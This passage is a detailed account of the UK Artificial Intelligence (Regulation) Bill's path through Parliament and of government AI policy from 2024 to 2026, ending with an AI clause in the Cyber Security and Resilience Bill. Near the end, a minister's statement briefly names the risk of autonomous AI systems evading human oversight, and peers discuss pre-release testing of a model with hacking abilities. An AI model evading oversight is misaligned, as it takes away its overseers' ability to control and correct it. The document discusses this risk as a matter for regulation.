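An election was due by January 2025 and Labour was well ahead in the polls, so its position mattered more than an opposition party's usually does. Baroness Twycross, standing in for Lord Leong, told the House that Labour would "support and welcome the principles behind" the bill but "remain open-minded on the current situation and solution". She promised that a Labour government would "act decisively and not delay" and would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. Lord Leong went further at third reading on 10 May, telling peers, "A Labour Government would urgently introduce binding regulation" (Parallel Parliament, *Third Reading*, 2024).

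Neither of them promised to pass Lord Holmes's bill or to create an AI Authority. The new body Labour had in mind was a regulatory innovation office, which would set targets for regulators' approval times. Lord Leong promised binding regulation immediately after warning about "the most powerful AI models", so he was probably thinking mainly of the companies that develop them. Lord Holmes's bill treated those companies like any others. He described Labour's position accurately when he thanked the party for supporting "all the principles set out in the Bill", but Labour had left itself free to write a completely different law.

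### From the Lords to the Commons

The Lords gave the bill its second reading without a vote and committed it to a committee of the whole House, which never met. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records the exchange on 24 April that cancelled the committee stage. Lord Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or wished to speak in committee, and peers agreed to discharge the order of commitment. The bill then skipped the report stage too.

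The lack of amendments is surprising, because peers had suggested several changes in March. Baroness Kidron had wanted to add children's rights and employment rights to the principles, Lord Ranger had objected to the health warnings, and Lord Davies of Brixton had asked what "relevant regulators" meant. Peers probably wanted to save time, since amendments would have meant more days of debate before the bill could leave the Lords. They may also have seen little point in perfecting a text that ministers were unlikely to adopt. The Lords therefore passed the bill without examining it line by line, and its drafting mistakes stayed in.

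The third reading took 13 minutes. Camrose listed what the government had done since March, including an advisory service, with up to £2 million of funding, for firms whose questions fall under more than one regulator. He then told peers that the government "do not support the Bill", which was blunter than the "reservations" he had expressed seven weeks earlier. When Lord Empey complained that the UK was losing momentum, Camrose replied that it was better to wait and legislate for specific risks than to pass "blanket legislation". Lord Holmes warned that if the UK passed no law of its own, businesses would follow the EU's AI Act.

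The privilege amendment that the Lords added that morning would, read literally, have left the AI Authority with no public money. *Privilege amendment*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, explains that in practice a committee of MPs removes this wording once the Commons have authorised the spending by a money resolution. The amendment therefore only left the question of money to the Commons, where ministers would have had to propose the resolution.

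The Lords sent the bill to the Commons on 10 May, but MPs never considered it. If an MP had taken charge of it, the standing orders would have required the Commons to record a first reading and print the bill again. Parliament's records show neither. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, a data record last updated on 29 May 2024, still lists the Lords as the bill's current House, and the only text on UK Parliament's main page for the bill dates from November 2023. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which uses the same data, marks the Commons stages as "Not yet reached". Lord Holmes had thanked colleagues in the Commons for their support, but apparently none of them had taken charge of the bill by the time the session ended.

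On 22 May Sunak called a general election for 4 July. UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) confirms that the session ended with prorogation on 24 May. Lord Holmes's bill therefore lapsed that day, two weeks after it passed the Lords.

### Whether the election killed the bill

The election ended the bill sooner, but at least five other private members' bills went through their last stages in the Lords on 24 May and became law the same day. They included one that made it an offence to abduct a pet dog or cat and another on paternity leave for bereaved fathers. All five had started in the Commons and already passed there. Parallel Parliament's *Lords PMBs of the 2023-24 Session* lists four bills that started in the Lords and passed there, including Lord Holmes's, but none of them became law. The government's data protection bill, into which Baroness Kidron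 had suggested moving Lord Holmes's proposals, also fell on 24 May.

Even without the election, an MP would have had to take charge of the bill and get it a second reading on one of the few remaining Fridays, probably without debate. A single objection would have stopped it each time, and government whips had good reason to object because their own minister had just opposed the bill. If it had got past them, ministers could still have declined to propose a money resolution, as they had with a bill brought by the Labour MP Afzal Khan. In UK Parliament's *Urgent Question* (2018), Khan called the government's actions deeply undemocratic, and Andrea Leadsom, then Leader of the Commons, replied that it was for the government of the day to initiate such resolutions.

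Only one private member's bill from the Lords became law in the previous session, even though no election cut that session short. According to Parallel Parliament, it was a government-supported bill on the secrecy of voting in polling stations.

Lord Holmes's bill would almost certainly have failed even without the election. About one in 20 Lords bills that reach the Commons become law, and the odds must be much worse for one that the government opposes, perhaps one in a hundred. Its only realistic chance was for ministers to change their minds. Lord Empey had told the House in March that a government takeover of the bill was "the only way that it will become law", and Lord Clement-Jones was "somewhat pessimistic" about that. On 10 May Lord Holmes hinted that opinion in Downing Street was moving on AI legislation. Even if he was right, ministers would probably have written a narrower bill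 of their own, since Camrose had just told peers that the government wanted to legislate for specific risks.

Without the election, Lord Holmes would probably have gained a few more months of publicity and, at best, a short debate in the Commons. The election brought Labour into government eight weeks after Lord Leong had promised binding regulation.

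## The second bill and government policy from 2024 to 2026

Labour won the election of 4 July 2024 and Keir Starmer became Prime Minister. In the King's Speech of 17 July his government announced that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" the developers of the most powerful AI models. This was more cautious than Lord Leong's promise, at third reading two months earlier, of urgent and binding regulation. The government gave no date and listed no AI bill for the session.

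### How a law on powerful models would differ from Lord Holmes's bill

The promised law on the most powerful models would have been much narrower than Lord Holmes's bill. It would have applied to a handful of companies, mostly before they released a model, and might have required them to test the model for dangerous abilities, report the results and give the AI Security Institute access. Lord Holmes wanted regulation across all sectors, covering every business that uses AI.

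Suppose a recruitment agency screens applicants with software built on a large language model. A law on powerful models would place new duties on the model's developer but not on the agency. Once ministers had made the regulations, Lord Holmes's bill would require the agency to have an AI officer and the developer to hand over records of its training data. The developer could still release the model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A country could sensibly have both laws, since they deal with different problems.

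### Eight case studies and a second bill

Lord Holmes published his report *8 Realities* in February 2025, shortly before he brought the bill back. *8 Realities* describes eight people affected by AI: a voter, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a job seeker, a teenager, a photographer, a transplant patient and a head teacher. They are archetypes based on real situations, so they illustrate kinds of harm but don't show how common each one is. The report also lists the clauses of his bill that could help.

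The benefit claimant is one of Holmes's stronger cases. He cited an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that a government algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. But the clause he relied on, which contains the bill's principles, would have bound only the AI Authority, not the Department for Work and Pensions. He also pointed readers to Lord Clement-Jones's separate bill on automated decisions by public authorities, which addressed the problem more directly.

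The bill is less suited to other cases. The scam victim transfers £200,000 after a call that seems to come from his boss. Holmes suggested that the labelling rules could help, but a fraudster who clones someone's voice would not label the call. For the voter, Holmes acknowledged research that found 16 viral cases of AI misinformation in the UK and no meaningful effect on election results. The transplant patient is a young woman who ranks low for a liver because the scoring formula uses age to help predict who will benefit. Her case is mainly a dispute about how to share out scarce livers, and it would exist even if doctors calculated the scores by hand.

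Lord Holmes introduced the second bill on 4 March 2025, but it never had a second reading. UK Parliament data republished by Westminster Brief shows no activity on the bill after that date.

The session then ran for another 14 months, more than twice as long as the first bill took to pass the Lords, so the bill did not fail for lack of time. Its place in the queue was probably a bigger problem, because Lord Holmes introduced it almost eight months into the session, after peers with high places in the ballot would have introduced theirs. The Lords had also debated practically the same text a year earlier, which made it harder to argue for another Friday debate.

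The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026) reproduces the Hansard entry for the end of the session. Labour was still in government, and IBTimes UK reported that Starmer faced his last Prime Minister's Questions of the session a few hours before prorogation. Lord Holmes does not appear to have introduced a third version in the session that opened on 13 May.

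### From a promised law to letters

Lord Holmes kept asking ministers about their own plans for AI legislation. On 17 November 2025 he asked when they would publish their consultation and introduce a bill (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). The government replied that ministers do not speculate about future sessions and said, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Governments often answer questions about future bills this way, but a consultation does not need a place in the legislative timetable. Sixteen months after the King's Speech, the government had still not given a date for the consultation.

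In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The Conservatives had asked the main regulators for similar plans two years earlier. Labour had promised to be more decisive on AI but was now using the same method, and the regulators still had no new legal duty.

In February 2026 Holmes complained that ministers had produced neither a draft bill nor consultation documents, although they had indicated that targeted laws might be needed on advanced AI, copyright and chatbots. When Alan Campbell, the Leader of the Commons, announced the date of the next King's Speech, he told MPs that the government would have delivered more than 50 bills since July 2024, according to AJ Bell's *King's speech with UK government's agenda set for May 13* (2026). Given that number of bills and its large majority, the government could have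 made room for an AI bill if it had wanted one.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create regulatory sandboxes across the economy, including for AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in the science and business departments, said that existing laws often assume a human will be present, for example in a vehicle or on a ship, and that companies developing autonomous vehicles or ships may need those laws adapted.

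Unlike the sandboxes in Lord Holmes's bill, these might relax legal requirements. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful pilot. He feared a "Henry VIII power grab". The text of the government's bill was not yet available, so he could not tell what limits it would contain.

### The debate of 4 June 2026

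Three weeks after the King's Speech, Lord Holmes secured a short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. It lasted just under an hour, and most of the 18 speakers had about two minutes each. Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the record.

Baroness Lloyd defended the government's policy of regulating AI at the point of use. She argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the consumer risks in their sectors and how companies in them compete. Regulators also have different objectives. An energy regulator, for example, has to consider decarbonisation, which is of little relevance to a regulator of lawyers. She added that the UK already regulates AI through laws such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law, some of which apply across sectors.

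Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, the former Lord Chief Justice, argued the opposite, using the legal profession as his example. He thought the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, were exactly the same as in other sectors. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably a single regulator. Baroness Lloyd replied that a single AI regulator in legal services would risk duplicating existing work. Her reply did not answer his argument for shared principles, which existing bodies could apply.

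Near the end, Lord Holmes asked what happens where there is "a domain with no competent regulator", and how the government would ensure that people faced consistent rules across areas such as education, health and benefits. Baroness Lloyd answered only the second question. She said that regulation always involves a balance and that consistency is not always "the most appropriate or first-order principle". This is a reasonable view of differences between regulators, but it does not address areas that have none. Lord Clement-Jones had raised the same gap in March 2024, using private workplaces as his example, and two governments had now left it open.

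### Why the government dropped its promise

Several peers asked what had become of the 2024 commitment. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked his own government why it had replaced a planned law on the most powerful models with "targeted regulation at the point of use". He argued that some risks begin when a company develops a model. His example was Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had decided not to release to the public. He said another company might not be so careful.

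Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked when the consultation would begin and whether ministers would require companies to test high-risk AI before release. President Trump had issued an order that week on reviewing new frontier models. She described the reviews as compulsory, but Lord Taylor of Warwick called them voluntary and said the UK should improve on the US scheme by making its own mandatory.

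Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew a different lesson from Mythos. Anthropic had given it to the AI Security Institute for testing although no law required it to, and he took this as evidence that companies have a commercial reason to care about safety. But one company's good behaviour is weak evidence about the rest, and Lord Watson was worried about the companies that would behave differently.

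Baroness Lloyd said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But she did not say why the government had dropped the law it had promised. When Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, interrupted to ask why, she repeated that sector regulators understand their sectors.

The King's Speech had referred only to developers of the most powerful models. Her answer might have been adequate if Labour had promised a cross-sector law, as Lord Harper said it had. The financial regulator's knowledge of banking is a good reason to let it supervise a bank's chatbot, but is irrelevant to whether a developer should test a new model for hacking abilities before anyone uses it. She had said that "most AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use, which left room for an exception,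 but nobody pressed her on it.

### What other peers proposed

Lord Harper wanted a "relatively short piece of legislation" requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. This was essentially the due regard duty that his party had announced in the White Paper but never introduced. Unlike Lord Holmes's bill, it would have bound the regulators. It would have cost little because it needed no new body, but it could not have helped in sectors without a regulator.

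Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, proposed making the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body. It was a unit inside the science department, so a future government could close it or change its purpose "overnight". He said it had been the only government body outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and he thought a permanent institute would show other countries that the UK was serious. He had entered the ballot with a private member's bill to do this, but the bill was not drawn.

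Under his proposal, the institute would test advanced systems before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The proposal would protect the institute against ministers, but he did not mention any power to make companies hand over their models. Without that power, a company could still refuse access. He was willing to let ministers use Henry VIII powers to act on the institute's advice, and suggested that this might include banning an AI system designed by another AI.

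Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, thought both Lord Holmes and the government were starting in the wrong place. She wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock chaired on human embryology in the 1980s, followed by a Green Paper and a White Paper, so that the public could debate the moral questions before Parliament legislated. Lord Harper had just complained that peers might still be discussing AI legislation in seven years' time. The Warnock precedent supports Harding's case on trust, but the process was slow. The committee started work in 1982 and reported in 1984, and the resulting Act did not pass until 1990.

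### The 89% figure

Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones both cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator, as evidence that the public agreed with them. Lord Clement-Jones said in the June debate that people wanted the regulator to have enforcement powers. If so, they wanted a stronger regulator than Lord Holmes's AI Authority, which would have had no such powers.

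Neither of them gave the question's wording or explained how the institute chose its respondents, and both matter when a figure is this high. People readily agree to a regulator when nobody mentions a drawback. Lord Clement-Jones also reported that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way of keeping pace with other countries. That figure is probably a better guide because the question included a reason for having fewer rules.

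### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

By autumn 2026 ministers were again discussing legislation, but not a general AI law. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In the June debate Baroness Lloyd had said that it covered all kinds of hazard "instead of specifying particular risks of technologies", so that it would not go out of date.

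On 12 October the Labour AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government was considering changes to deal with AI specifically. In his written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he told MPs that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own and that the UK could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks. He wanted better protection against cyber attacks and against loss of control, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as autonomous systems evading human oversight. He also wanted ways to report near misses, so that organisations could learn from them before an incident caused serious harm.

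Narayan reported that ministers had spent the previous weeks working with AI companies and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to models. This gives some support to the peers who wanted a law, since the government could lose access that it has to keep negotiating. In the Cabinet Office's press release, he told companies they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

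A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Narayan had said that ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services, but a week left little time for that.

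Critics thought the clause granted a much larger power. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and sanction those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill. On that reading, the clause partly fulfils Labour's 2024 promise, but it applies to developers through the services that depend on their models, not through a general duty.

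Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. Ministers had tabled the clause for the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected only one real chance to debate it. The clause left the detail to regulations, as did much of Lord Holmes's bill. Peers were already uneasy about ministers' powers elsewhere in the Cyber Bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of proposed amendments, includes one from Lord Clement-Jones to remove a power to change the Act's own rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for a code of practice. He was following a recommendation from the Delegated Powers Committee, which had criticised similar powers in Lord Holmes's first bill.

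Her argument about the drawbacks of new rules is weaker. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no general AI law, so most of its delays must have had other causes, such as data protection law or the companies' commercial plans. The figures do suggest that the UK has something to lose if new rules put developers off, because it depends heavily on models from abroad.

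The clause would do little for the people in *8 Realities*. It concerns the security of essential services, so it would not help a graduate rejected by screening software or a photographer whose pictures a company has used for training. It also does not create an authority to look for gaps between regulators. MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that it was due back in the Lords on 7 December. The bill had not become law by the start of that month.
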